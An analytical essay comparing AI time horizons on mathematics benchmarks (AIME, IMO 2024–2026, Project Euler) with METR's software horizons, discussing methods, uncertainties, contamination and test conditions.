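The longest AIME question has an adjusted time of 238 minutes, so any horizon above about four hours is an extrapolation. With β = 0.6, a model's horizon reaches four hours when it scores about 85%. In the table, o1's horizon is within the range of the questions, while those of o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini are beyond it. The exam has no questions long enough to test whether o4-mini would succeed half the time on problems with an adjusted time of 13 hours.

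In independent tests, the leading models of early 2025 scored almost exactly at this boundary. Vals AI measured 86.5% for o3-mini, 85.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.3% for o3 and 83.7% for o4-mini. Epoch AI averaged results from the 2025 AIME, the Mock AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament and got 85% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, raised the record to 88%.

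o4-mini's score from Vals AI implies a horizon of 3.5 hours, about a quarter of the 13 hours in the table. It also ranks last of the four models in the Vals AI results, but first in the table. Even o3-mini's score is uncertain, because the chart description in OpenAI's original announcement gives 83.6% on the 2024 exam, not 87.3%. The lower figure would reduce its horizon from 5.2 to 3.4 hours, which is within the range covered by the questions.

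A slope steeper than 0.6 would also shorten the top horizons. METR's range of 50 to 200 minutes or more is much lower than the horizons in the last rows of the table, and METR cautioned that many of its horizons extend beyond the tasks in the benchmark. On its software suite, METR puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of about two in each direction and says it grows as models approach the suite's ceiling. The Mock AIME has 45 questions, about a quarter as many as the original software suite, so its top horizons are unlikely to be more precise.

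Models may also have seen some of the questions during training. Vals AI warns in *AIME Benchmark* that the questions and answers are public, and found it suspicious that models did significantly better on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one. Memorized answers would raise a model's horizon without improving its ability, but they cannot explain most of the rise. OpenAI released o3-mini before the 2025 exam took place in February, and the model scored 86.5% on that exam in OpenAI's chart, less than a point below its score on the 2024 exam.

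Newer models have since beaten these scores. According to Epoch AI, publicly available models now score above 95% on all but the hardest problems of AIME difficulty.

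## Olympiad gold in July 2025 and the ninety-minute problem

AIME questions are too short to test horizons beyond about four hours. Olympiad problems are harder, so AI results at the IMO give some evidence about longer horizons. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together came within a point of a gold medal. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score.

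### From silver to gold

The 2024 systems were specialized. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points. Gold required 29 that year, according to IMO's *Results*. The test did not follow contest rules, since people first had to translate each problem into formal language. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem within 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took three days to solve its three. Contestants have nine hours for all six.

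Conditions in 2025 were much closer to those of the contest. OpenAI gave an experimental general-purpose reasoning model the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours. The model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score, but the IMO itself did not mark them (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). IMO markers did grade the proofs from Google DeepMind's advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel. Luong and Lockhart announced that result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), two days after OpenAI announced its own.

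Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, so each scored 35 points, the cut-off for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, 72 won gold medals, 46 of them with 35 points.

Harmonic, a company that builds theorem-proving software, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. *Aristotle* (2025) describes how its developers translated the six problem statements by hand and the system did the rest. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, ByteDance's formal system solved four problems, and the formal systems took days.

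Models that the public could use did far worse. *MathArena* (2025) tests such models on new contests as soon as the problems appear, before developers can train on them, and has two human judges mark each proof. On the 2025 IMO, the public models scored below 40%, short of the 19 points (45%) needed for a bronze medal. The best of those available before the contest was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that none of five leading public models, including Gemini, produced a completely correct solution. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Gemini solved problem 3 in at least one of four attempts.

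### Wei's scale of human times

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result, he described it as the latest step on a scale of how long problems take top human solvers. The scale starts at about 0.1 minute for GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps each. It rises to about 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO.

On this scale, time horizons grew a thousandfold in the 28 months between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, and the IMO results. That is one doubling every 2.8 months, close to the three months that METR estimated for the Mock AIME. The agreement is only rough, because Wei gave one round number per contest and the scores on GSM8K and the IMO are not equally high.

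Wei's figure of 10 minutes for an AIME problem is close to the exam's average of 12 minutes per question. But METR's success-adjusted time for the last AIME question is almost four hours, more than twice Wei's figure for a typical IMO problem, even though the IMO is a much harder contest.

The two sets of times refer to different people. Most of METR's four hours is time its 10-point contestant spends on failed attempts, whereas Wei used top solvers, who seldom fail at AIME questions. With a 14-point contestant, METR's method gives 34 minutes for question 15, much closer to Wei's figure. A model that has mastered the AIME therefore has a horizon of tens of minutes on Wei's scale and several hours on METR's. Comparing Wei's 100 minutes for the IMO with METR's 238 minutes for a hard AIME question would wrongly suggest that the time horizon fell when models reached olympiad gold.

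### What five solved problems imply about a horizon

Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and some commentators inferred from the gold scores that the systems had an 80% horizon of more than 90 minutes. To test this, suppose that all six problems take 90 minutes of human time and that a system solves each one independently with probability p. Leaving partial credit aside, it reaches 35 points by solving five or six, which has the probability

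$$6p^5(1-p) + p^6$$

The horizons below convert p with METR's average software slope, β = 0.6.

| Success rate per problem | Chance of solving five or more | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | 5% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 11% | 1.5 hours |
| 74% | 51% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 66% | 7.4 hours |
| 95% | 97% | 45 hours |

A system that solves 80% of such problems is six times as likely to score gold as one that solves half. A gold score is therefore good evidence that the 50% horizon is above 90 minutes, but weaker evidence about the 80% horizon, since a system needs a success rate of only 74% for an even chance of gold. The result also doesn't set a firm upper limit on the horizon. A system that solves 95% of such problems, which would have a 45-hour horizon, would still miss exactly one of the six in 23% of contests.

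The second gold adds less evidence than an independent result would, because both systems faced the same six problems and solved the same five. If two systems each had a 50% chance of solving each problem and their results were independent, both would reach gold only 1.2% of the time. But models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, as METR found with GPT-5 on software, so an unusually easy set of problems would help both systems.

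Epoch AI argues that 2025 was such a year. Evan Chen, who coaches the American IMO team, rates the difficulty of the five solved problems from 5 to 25 and that of problem 6, which he calls "brutal", at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI therefore saw the gold scores mainly as a gain in reliability. Each system had a single submission per problem and made no logical error in five long proofs.

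A medal is also a poor unit of measurement because its cut-off depends on how the human contestants score. In 2024, four solved problems plus one point was enough for gold. A system with a 50% success rate on each problem solves four or more of six problems 34% of the time, about three times as often as it solves five or more.

### Adjusting the times for success

Problem 6 clearly does not take the same 90 minutes as the other problems, and METR's success adjustment can distinguish it from them. The table shows this adjustment for six national teams. Marks for the British team come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), and marks for the other five come from the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. A contestant counts as successful only if they scored all seven points on a problem.

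| 2025 problem | Chen's rating | Full marks, of 36 contestants | Success-adjusted time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (combinatorics and geometry) | 5 | 31 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 (geometry) | 20 | 26 | 2.1 hours |
| 3 (number theory) | 25 | 13 | 4.2 hours |
| 4 (number theory) | 15 | 27 | 2.0 hours |
| 5 (algebra) | 15 | 23 | 2.3 hours |
| 6 (combinatorics) | 50 | 0 | about 36 to 315 hours |

None of the 36 solved problem 6, so the estimate of its time uses all 630 contestants. Twenty-six contestants scored above 35, which requires points on problem 6. Some of them earned only partial credit on it, so 26 overstates the number who solved it unless many others solved problem 6 but failed an easier one. Using 26 gives about 36 hours as the shortest plausible time. Three members of China's team had perfect scores, so at least three people solved the problem and the time cannot exceed 315 hours.

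The six teams finished between 8th and 42nd of 110 countries and earned 63% of the available points, compared with 44% for all contestants. The first five times would therefore be longer for the whole field, but shorter for top solvers of the kind Wei had in mind. The six top scorers on the British and Singaporean teams all scored zero on problem 6, so even three of them would not help with it.

 In all, the six teams had nine gold medallists, and none of them earned a point on that problem.

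Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but far fewer are enough. No language model found the right number or proved that it was the smallest. Dividing a full 90 minutes by contestants' success rate probably overstates the human effort, since many contestants spend little time on the last problem. Even so, this adjustment changes the estimated length of problem 6 from 90 minutes, the same as every other problem, to at least eight times the length of problem 3.

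Both gold-winning systems solved the five problems that take up to 4.2 hours and failed problem 6, which takes 36 hours or more. With no problems in between, a very steep curve that crosses 50% anywhere in that gap fits the results perfectly. The steeper the curve, the better it fits, so the data cannot determine the slope. With the slope held at 0.6, the fixed-slope method gives a horizon of 33 hours if problem 6 takes 36 hours, and 80 hours if it takes 315 hours. If every problem counts as 90 minutes, the same five solutions give a horizon of 9.6 hours. The horizon therefore depends more on the treatment of problem 6 than on the five problems the systems solved.

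### Whether human time predicts failure

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, rejects solving time as a measure of difficulty. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, he said that the hour and a half allowed for an IMO problem gives only some upper bound on its difficulty. Professional mathematicians might take longer than contestants on many of these problems, because they would explore more and lack the motivation of a contest. Contestants also know that a limited set of techniques will be enough, which researchers can't assume. If professionals did take longer, a time horizon based on their solving times would be longer than one based on the contestants' times, for the same AI system and problems.

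Litt also saw a difficulty with the alternative, in which mathematicians judge a problem's difficulty from the finished proof. They may decide that any problem a model has solved was easy after all. Human times have the advantage that researchers can set them before the model attempts the problem. In the same interview, Litt also used time as a shorthand, describing the hardest problems then within reach of AI as ones that a strong student could solve in a couple of hours.

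This objection only partly undermines time horizons. They require AI systems to fail more often on problems that take people longer, but human time need not measure difficulty in any deep sense. If professionals needed twice as long as contestants on every problem, all the horizons would double, but the order of the problems, the slope and the doubling time would stay the same. The objection is more serious if professionals are slower than contestants on some problems and faster on others, because the choice of reference solver would then change the order. Even contestants differ from each other in this way. In the IMO's 2025 marks, one contestant solved problem 3 but scored 1 on problem 2 and 0 on problem 5, both of which most of the 36 found easier.

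The 2025 results are only weak evidence of a link between human time and AI failure. OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Harmonic's systems all failed only the problem that people found hardest. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that SU-01, a later model, also scored 35 points on the 2025 problems and failed the same one. But a system that fails one of six problems at random has a 17% chance of failing the hardest. More systems failing the same problem would show that this problem is hard for AI, but not that AI generally finds harder problems more difficult.

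The 2024 results fit the link much less well. *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025) gives the marks of all 609 contestants, which allows a complete calculation.

| 2024 problem | Full marks, of 609 contestants | Success-adjusted time | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 413 | 2.2 hours | Solved |
| 2 | 156 | 5.9 hours | Solved |
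| 3 | 8 | 114 hours | Not solved |
| 4 | 393 | 2.3 hours | Solved |
| 5 | 154 | 5.9 hours | Not solved |
| 6 | 5 | 183 hours | Solved |

The systems solved the problem that took people the longest but failed one that took people a thirtieth as long. They also solved only one of Problems 2 and 5, which took people almost the same time. METR regards human time as a poor predictor when the slope of the fitted logistic curve is below 0.25. The slope for these six results is about 0.24, but six results are far too few to establish it.

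The proofs help explain the mismatch. People solve problem 6 of 2024 by building up abstract properties of an unknown function. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly and produced what Epoch AI calls a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, which few people would attempt by hand. Problems 3 and 5 were combinatorics problems that did not allow this approach.

Problem 1 of 2025 was the easiest of that year for people, but none of the public models that MathArena tested before Epoch AI's analysis solved it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, which takes more than twice as long on the adjusted times. The key step in problem 1 is to see that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle of points, which reduces a large case to a smaller one. The gold-winning systems needed paragraphs of algebra to establish this.

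Results from 2026 are also mixed. SU-01 solved five of the six USAMO problems that year, including problems 3 and 6, usually the hardest, but failed problem 2. At the 2026 IMO, however, the system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and earned one point each on problems 3 and 6.

Six problems a year are too few to show whether human time predicts AI failure on olympiad problems. The steady slopes on the Mock AIME are better evidence, but they come from shorter problems that need only a numerical answer. A useful olympiad estimate would need dozens of problems, many of them between 4 and 36 hours on the adjusted scale, and repeated attempts at each.

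### Test conditions

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a child, warned after the 2025 contest that an AI system's measured ability can vary by orders of magnitude with the resources it gets and how its developers report the results. He asked readers to imagine a human team whose leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, supplies textbooks and software, lets all six work together, or submits only the best of their six solutions. A team that would normally miss bronze might then reach gold. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose developers had not disclosed their method before the contest.

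OpenAI's account rules out some of these changes, since its model worked within the time limit and without tools. The account leaves out how much computing power the model used and how many attempts ran in parallel. Google DeepMind disclosed that its system explored solutions in parallel and had access to a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on IMO problems.

Official marking did not resolve these questions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points and praised the clarity of the proofs. But he said the IMO could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce them. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by one of the contest's markers, adds that no formal rules governed AI participation in 2025. The marker was concerned about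 transparency, since the IMO publishes a contestant's mark even when it is zero, while an AI developer could stay silent about a poor result. The announced scores would then overstate how well such systems do on average.

Parallel attempts can greatly lengthen a horizon. If a system has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, it solves a 90-minute problem half the time. With four independent attempts and the ability to always recognize a correct one, its success rate rises to 94%, and with β = 0.6 its horizon becomes 34 hours. Real systems gain less because their attempts are not independent and they sometimes choose a wrong proof, but the gains are still large. SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO when it wrote each solution directly and 35 with additional computing at test time, though an automatic grader marked the first set of solutions and human experts marked the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which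 fell short of bronze in MathArena's test, solved five of the six problems when other researchers had it repeatedly check and revise its work.

MathArena's test also used multiple attempts. For each of the four solutions MathArena marked, the model wrote 32 candidates and compared them in pairs until one was left. The gap between public and experimental systems in July 2025 therefore came partly from how well their developers organized and used computing, not only from the underlying models.

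Success-adjusted human times make the comparison less even because they include the time people spend on failed attempts, while the AI's discarded attempts are not counted. If 32 people each spend 90 minutes on a problem and one solves it, the problem counts as 48 hours of human work. A system that tries the same problem 32 times and submits one correct proof gets full credit for a 48-hour problem. A developer interested in what a system can eventually solve may reasonably accept this. Comparisons between one year's systems and the next, or between mathematics and software, would require similar numbers of attempts and similar amounts of computing, and the 2025 announcements do not give enough detail to check either.

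## Recorded solving times on Project Euler, 2025 to 2026

The horizons for AIME and IMO problems depend on human times that METR assumed or that follow from the length of the exam. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) instead uses solving times recorded on the Project Euler website. Measured against the site's five fastest solvers, the best models of early 2026 had 50% horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours.

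### Problems that need an idea and a program

Project Euler has published mathematical problems online since 2001. Each answer is a single number, and Project Euler says that most problems require a computer program as well as mathematical insight. Trying every possibility is usually far too slow. *What if we have 90 minutes only to teach programming?* (2026) explains that even with a good idea, the solver still has to compute several cases.

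Project Euler members can use any software and take as long as they like, whereas AIME contestants work by hand for three hours and submit their answers once. Members learn immediately whether an answer is right, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. The site records how long after a problem's publication each member first submits the correct answer, and until mid-2026 it published the fastest times for every problem. Competition for these times is strong. The essay *Some Reflections on Solving Every Project Euler Problem* describes very able people waiting eagerly for each new release.

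The AI results come from MathArena, which adds the latest problem to its tests every week. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model can make up to 200 tool calls per problem, mostly to run programs in Python or C++. MathArena originally allowed 20, which was enough for the models of September 2025. Raising the limit to 200 lifted the score of DeepSeek-v3.2, an open Chinese model, from 25% to 50%, so its estimated time horizon would have been much shorter under the old limit.

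Holmes and Schmitt used 3,840 attempts on 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. The attempts came from 26 configurations, each a model at a given level of reasoning effort, sometimes inside a program that lets it plan, retry or check its work. They dropped one configuration because MathArena had run it only on seven problems that the basic models had failed. Among the rest, GPT-5.4 attempted all 50 problems, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted only the first 28, because MathArena stops testing a model on new problems once its developer releases a successor.

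For each problem, the human time is the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded times. The typical problem took 26 minutes by this measure. Holmes and Schmitt fitted METR's logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the curve 1,000 times, each time using problems drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed. The intervals below contain the middle 90% of the results.

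| Model | 50% horizon in hours (interval) | 80% horizon in hours (interval) | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.28 (2.74–10.14) | 1.35 (0.89–2.27) | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.38 (1.77–9.25) | 1.27 (0.72–2.55) | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.57 (1.75–5.03) | 1.30 (0.97–2.17) | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.82 (1.21–3.05) | 0.74 (0.49–1.15) | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 (0.46–1.01) | 0.35 (0.22–0.58) | 65% |
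| GPT-5 | 0.56 (0.38–0.84) | 0.23 (0.13–0.38) | 58% |
| o4-mini | 0.37 (0.26–0.54) | 0.18 (0.13–0.28) | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 (0.03–0.15) | 0.04 (0.01–0.10) | 15% |

The intervals for the top three models overlap so much that the models' order is uncertain. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than these models' 50% horizons, so those estimates depend largely on a few problems. Many more problems have solving times near the 80% horizons, which are almost the same for all three models.

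The time people take to solve a problem predicts AI success better here than on METR's software tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4's two horizons implies a slope of β = 0.83, compared with an average of about 0.6 for software. The slope is 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results support the claim that AI systems fail more often on mathematics that takes people longer, and they are much stronger evidence for it than six olympiad problems can give.

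The horizons on Project Euler are far shorter than those from the AIME. The horizon for o4-mini is 22 minutes, whereas its AIME scores imply 3.5 to 13 hours. Both the problems and the reference solvers differ. METR used a 10-point contestant and counted failed attempts, whereas Holmes and Schmitt used times from the five fastest people on a site where more than 150,000 members have solved at least 25 problems.

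Models also had longer horizons when they ran inside programs that gave them more structure. GPT-5's horizon rose from 0.56 to 1.44 hours in one program, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours in another. These programs could submit several answers and learn whether each was right, as people on the site can, while the models in the table had to give one final answer without feedback. The comparison is loose because the numbers of problems and attempts also differed. The estimate for the second program is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.82 to more than 100 hours.

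### How fast the horizon grew

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, has a horizon of 0.09 hours, or about five minutes. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, has a horizon 47 times as long. Holmes and Schmitt fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of all the models in the table except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these seven models set a record when it came out. The line gives a doubling time of about 75 days.

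Because the line is fitted to only seven points, the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a large influence on it. o4-mini came out three weeks later and has four times the horizon. Refitting the line without Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a doubling time of about 90 days, the same as METR's estimate of three months for the Mock AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score on Project Euler probably has more to do with programming or tool use than with mathematics, since the model matched o4-mini in Epoch AI's average of AIME-style contests.

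### From the fastest solver to the fastest fifty

Project Euler measures solving times from when a problem is published, even if a solver first sees it two days later. Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers because those solvers probably started almost immediately. They also repeated the calculation with other numbers of solvers.

| Solvers averaged | Typical human time | GPT-5.4 horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro horizon |
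| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest 1 | 16 minutes | 2.68 hours | 2.66 hours | 1.73 hours |
| Fastest 3 | 21 minutes | 3.50 hours | 3.06 hours | 2.16 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.28 hours | 3.38 hours | 2.57 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 37 minutes | 7.16 hours | 4.30 hours | 4.03 hours |
| Fastest 20 | 1.1 hours | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3.3 hours | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

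GPT-5.4's horizon grows 40-fold from the first row to the last, even though its answers are the same throughout. The typical human time grows only about 12-fold. The extra growth probably comes from the hard problems, where late starts matter most. Fifty people waiting for the release can all finish an easy problem quickly, but the fiftieth solver of a hard one may have started the next day, or slept and gone to work before finishing. The release hour also moves by three hours from one week to the next, so some problems come out in the middle of the night for any given solver. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to ten solvers and behind it with twenty or fifty.

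The figure of 107 hours therefore mostly measures elapsed time rather than work. The shorter times, however, understate the work an expert would typically need. The five fastest solvers can be different people on each problem, so the average reflects whoever happened to see the right idea soonest and excludes people who failed or took longer. Timing the same group of experts on every problem would give longer human times and longer horizons. Holmes and Schmitt therefore see their horizons as probable lower bounds, provided that at least five capable people started each problem promptly and worked without a break.

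### Gowers's proposal about search

Holmes and Schmitt began the work to test an idea from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist. At a workshop in September 2025, Gowers proposed that both mathematicians and AI systems search for a proof partly by chance, but that the expected time grows much faster for AI as the proof gets longer. An AI could then be far quicker on short proofs and still fall behind on long ones. Holmes and Schmitt expressed this as a power law:

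$$t_{\text{machine}} = a\,t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

The constant a is small if the machine is faster at each step. An exponent b above 1 means that the machine's effort grows faster than human effort. With b = 1.3, for example, a problem that takes people ten times as long takes the machine about 20 times as much effort.

A simplified model shows where such an exponent could come from. Suppose a proof is a string of N symbols from an alphabet of A symbols, so checking every possible string takes A^N steps. Good judgement rules out most strings in advance, which has the same effect as shortening the proof to pN symbols, where p is smaller for better judgement. If p is 0.3 for people and 0.4 for machines, people need A^(0.3N) steps and machines need A^(0.4N). The number of steps for machines is then the number for people raised to the power 0.4/0.3, so b = 1.33.

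Holmes and Schmitt measured machine effort in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, including those in its hidden reasoning. They divided all the tokens a model used on a problem by its number of correct answers. If a model makes four attempts of 50,000 tokens each and gets two right, the result is 100,000 tokens per correct answer. Counting only successful attempts would have left out much of the effort, because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. They then fitted the power law to the problems that each model solved at least half the time.

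The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations, the opposite of what Gowers had predicted. It was 0.64 for GPT-5.4, with a 90% interval from 0.49 to 0.80, so the model used only 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that took people ten times as long. The exponents for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.72) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47) also had intervals entirely below 1. The five exponents above 1 all came from models running inside larger programs, and one of those was estimated from only four problems.

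This result is less certain than the intervals suggest. The fitting method, ordinary least squares, treats the human times as exact, so random errors in them lower b. Treating the token costs as exact and putting all the error in the human times instead means dividing b by R², the share of the variation that the fitted line explains. This gives 1.19 for GPT-5.4, 1.28 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the errors are random, each model's true exponent lies between the two estimates. The human times certainly contain errors, so an exponent slightly above 1 remains possible for two of the three best models.

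The exponent also depends on which problems are included in the fit. Lowering the required success rate to 25% adds harder problems and raises GPT-5.4's exponent to 0.75, while increasing it to 75% reduces the exponent to 0.51. The hardest problems, those a model never solves, can't be included because their cost per correct answer is infinite. Gowers's prediction was about long proofs, for which this method is least informative.

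Holmes and Schmitt offered several explanations for the low exponents. One is that Project Euler mixes mathematics with programming, and AI is especially fast at programming. In their example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. This explains why the model is faster overall, but b depends on how its advantage changes with difficulty. If programming took up the same share of the work on easy and hard problems, b would still be 1, so the explanation requires that share to grow with difficulty. Holmes and Schmitt did not measure whether it does.

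Another of their explanations is that models use unnecessary tokens checking easy answers. A rough calculation suggests that this could be enough to produce an exponent of 0.64, even if token use otherwise grows in direct proportion to human time. GPT-5.4's fitted line gives about 18,500 tokens for a 10-minute problem and 143,000 for a four-hour one. A fixed overhead of 13,000 tokens per problem, plus about nine tokens for each second of human time, gives the same two figures. On a one-hour problem the two formulas differ by only about a quarter, which is hard to detect in such scattered data.

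Holmes and Schmitt suggested that models that do so well on Project Euler had contributed little to research because they know many standard techniques but may be poor at inventing new ones. They also suggested that models lose track of long arguments and have no good way to continue a project over weeks. But by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers responded to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved ten major problems, including one he considered among the most important in group theory.

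Gowers still sees weaknesses in how models search. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports his experience with GPT-5.6 Pro on open problems. The model often reduced a question to a narrower one, which seemed promising until it had done so five times without obvious progress. He suspects this is partly because published proofs leave out the dead ends that could help a model learn to judge an approach. These are one mathematician's impressions, but they concern the kind of long search that the Project Euler data barely cover.

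### Exponential and logistic success curves

Holmes and Schmitt also tested a simpler alternative to METR's logistic curve. Suppose that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the length of the task measured in human time. Its chance of success then falls exponentially:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

Here H is the half-life, or 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord had also proposed a constant failure rate in 2025 to explain METR's software results. The exponential curve's only adjustable number is H, while the logistic curve also has an adjustable slope.

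To fit the exponential, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six equal groups and averaged each model's success rate in each group. Across 22 configurations, the curve explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups, and for GPT-5.4 it explained 99%. It fit some others poorly, including GPT-5.1 (47%) and GPT-5 (65%). GPT-5.4's half-life was 4.07 hours, close to its logistic horizon of 4.28 hours. The two curves predict the following success rates for GPT-5.4.

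| Human time | Exponential | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 52% |
| 12 hours | 13% | 22% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 11% |

The curves differ clearly only on problems that take many hours, and the set has very few of those. The choice of curve therefore hardly affects the horizon, but it greatly affects predictions about longer problems.

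The 80% horizons also test the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Under this model, a system's 50% horizon is always about three times its 80% horizon. GPT-5.4 fits this well, with a ratio of 3.2. For the other 18 configurations with reported horizons, the ratio is 1.6 to 2.7, so their success rates fall faster with problem length than a constant failure rate would imply. On METR's original software tasks, the ratio was four to six, so success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. The half-life model thus seems to be a fair approximation in both areas, but not a close match in either.

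The fitting method also favoured the exponential. Holmes and Schmitt had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a faster fall would show up in those groups. The estimated half-life also depends on the number of groups, ranging from 3.8 to 5.0 hours for GPT-5.4 when that number varies from four to eight.

Even a perfect fit would not show that small mistakes accumulate at a steady rate. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one key simplification, after which there is little work left to get wrong. They consider the idea of steadily accumulating mistakes more natural for long proofs with many similar steps.

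### Solvers who may have used AI

AI tools became much better during the year these problems came out, and Holmes and Schmitt warned that some of the fastest solvers may have used AI. On July 3, 2026, ten days after the date of their paper, Project Euler (2026) said it had removed its tables of fastest solvers because cheats and members using generative AI were increasingly polluting the data.

If some solvers used AI, the recorded human times would be too short, and so would the estimated horizons. The effect would be largest on the newest problems, which only the newer models attempted. The newer models' horizons would therefore be underestimated more than the older models', and the true growth could be faster than one doubling every 75 days.

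More seriously, the human times would partly reflect how easily AI solves each problem. If AI can solve a problem quickly, someone using it can post a very fast time, while problems that AI can't solve keep their long human times. Human time would then predict AI success partly because AI had produced some of the times. This would make the slopes too steep. It would also widen the gap in human times between easy and hard problems, which lowers the exponent b. Holmes and Schmitt could not identify the affected times, so the size of these effects is unknown.

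Project Euler had also used the fastest times to rate the difficulty of its problems, but found that they were biased for certain types of problem. Its new ratings combine several other measures, and it warned members that some problems' ratings would rise or fall substantially. It also planned to show the average completion time of the site's most skilled solvers on each problem's page. This average could be a better reference than the fastest five times if the group stays much the same across problems, though the group would still have to exclude people who use AI. Because the old tables are gone, researchers can no longer get the fastest five times for newer problems from the public pages.

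## Mathematics and software horizons side by side, 2025 to 2026

The comparison between mathematics and software depends heavily on the mathematics test. On the AIME, the leading models of 2025 had horizons about as long as their software horizons or a few times longer. On Project Euler, models from 2025 and early 2026 had horizons several times shorter than in software.

In its July 2025 study, METR grouped contest mathematics, science questions, competitive programming and its own software suite together, with leading horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. The software suite was in the middle, at about 100 minutes. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in this group. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, still called the mathematics and software horizons "fairly similar".

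The table compares horizons for individual models. The AIME horizons come from applying METR's fixed-slope method to overall scores, and the Project Euler horizons are based on the five fastest solvers. Bracketed ranges are 90% intervals for Project Euler and 95% for software.

| Model | Date | AIME | Project Euler | METR software | Mathematics relative to software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
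| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 minute | – | 5 minutes (3–10) | 5 times shorter |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4 to 9 hours | – | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | 2 to 4.5 times longer |
| Leading models in METR's study | July 2025 | In the 50 to 200+ minute group | – | About 100 minutes | Roughly level |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 6 hours | 20 minutes (14–26) | 1.8 hours (0.8–3.9) | 3 times longer on the AIME, 5.5 times shorter on Project Euler |
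| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 34 minutes (23–50) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | 6 times shorter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | – | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 3.4 hours (1.8–9.3) | 12 hours (5.3–66) | 3.5 times shorter |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | – | – | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) | – |

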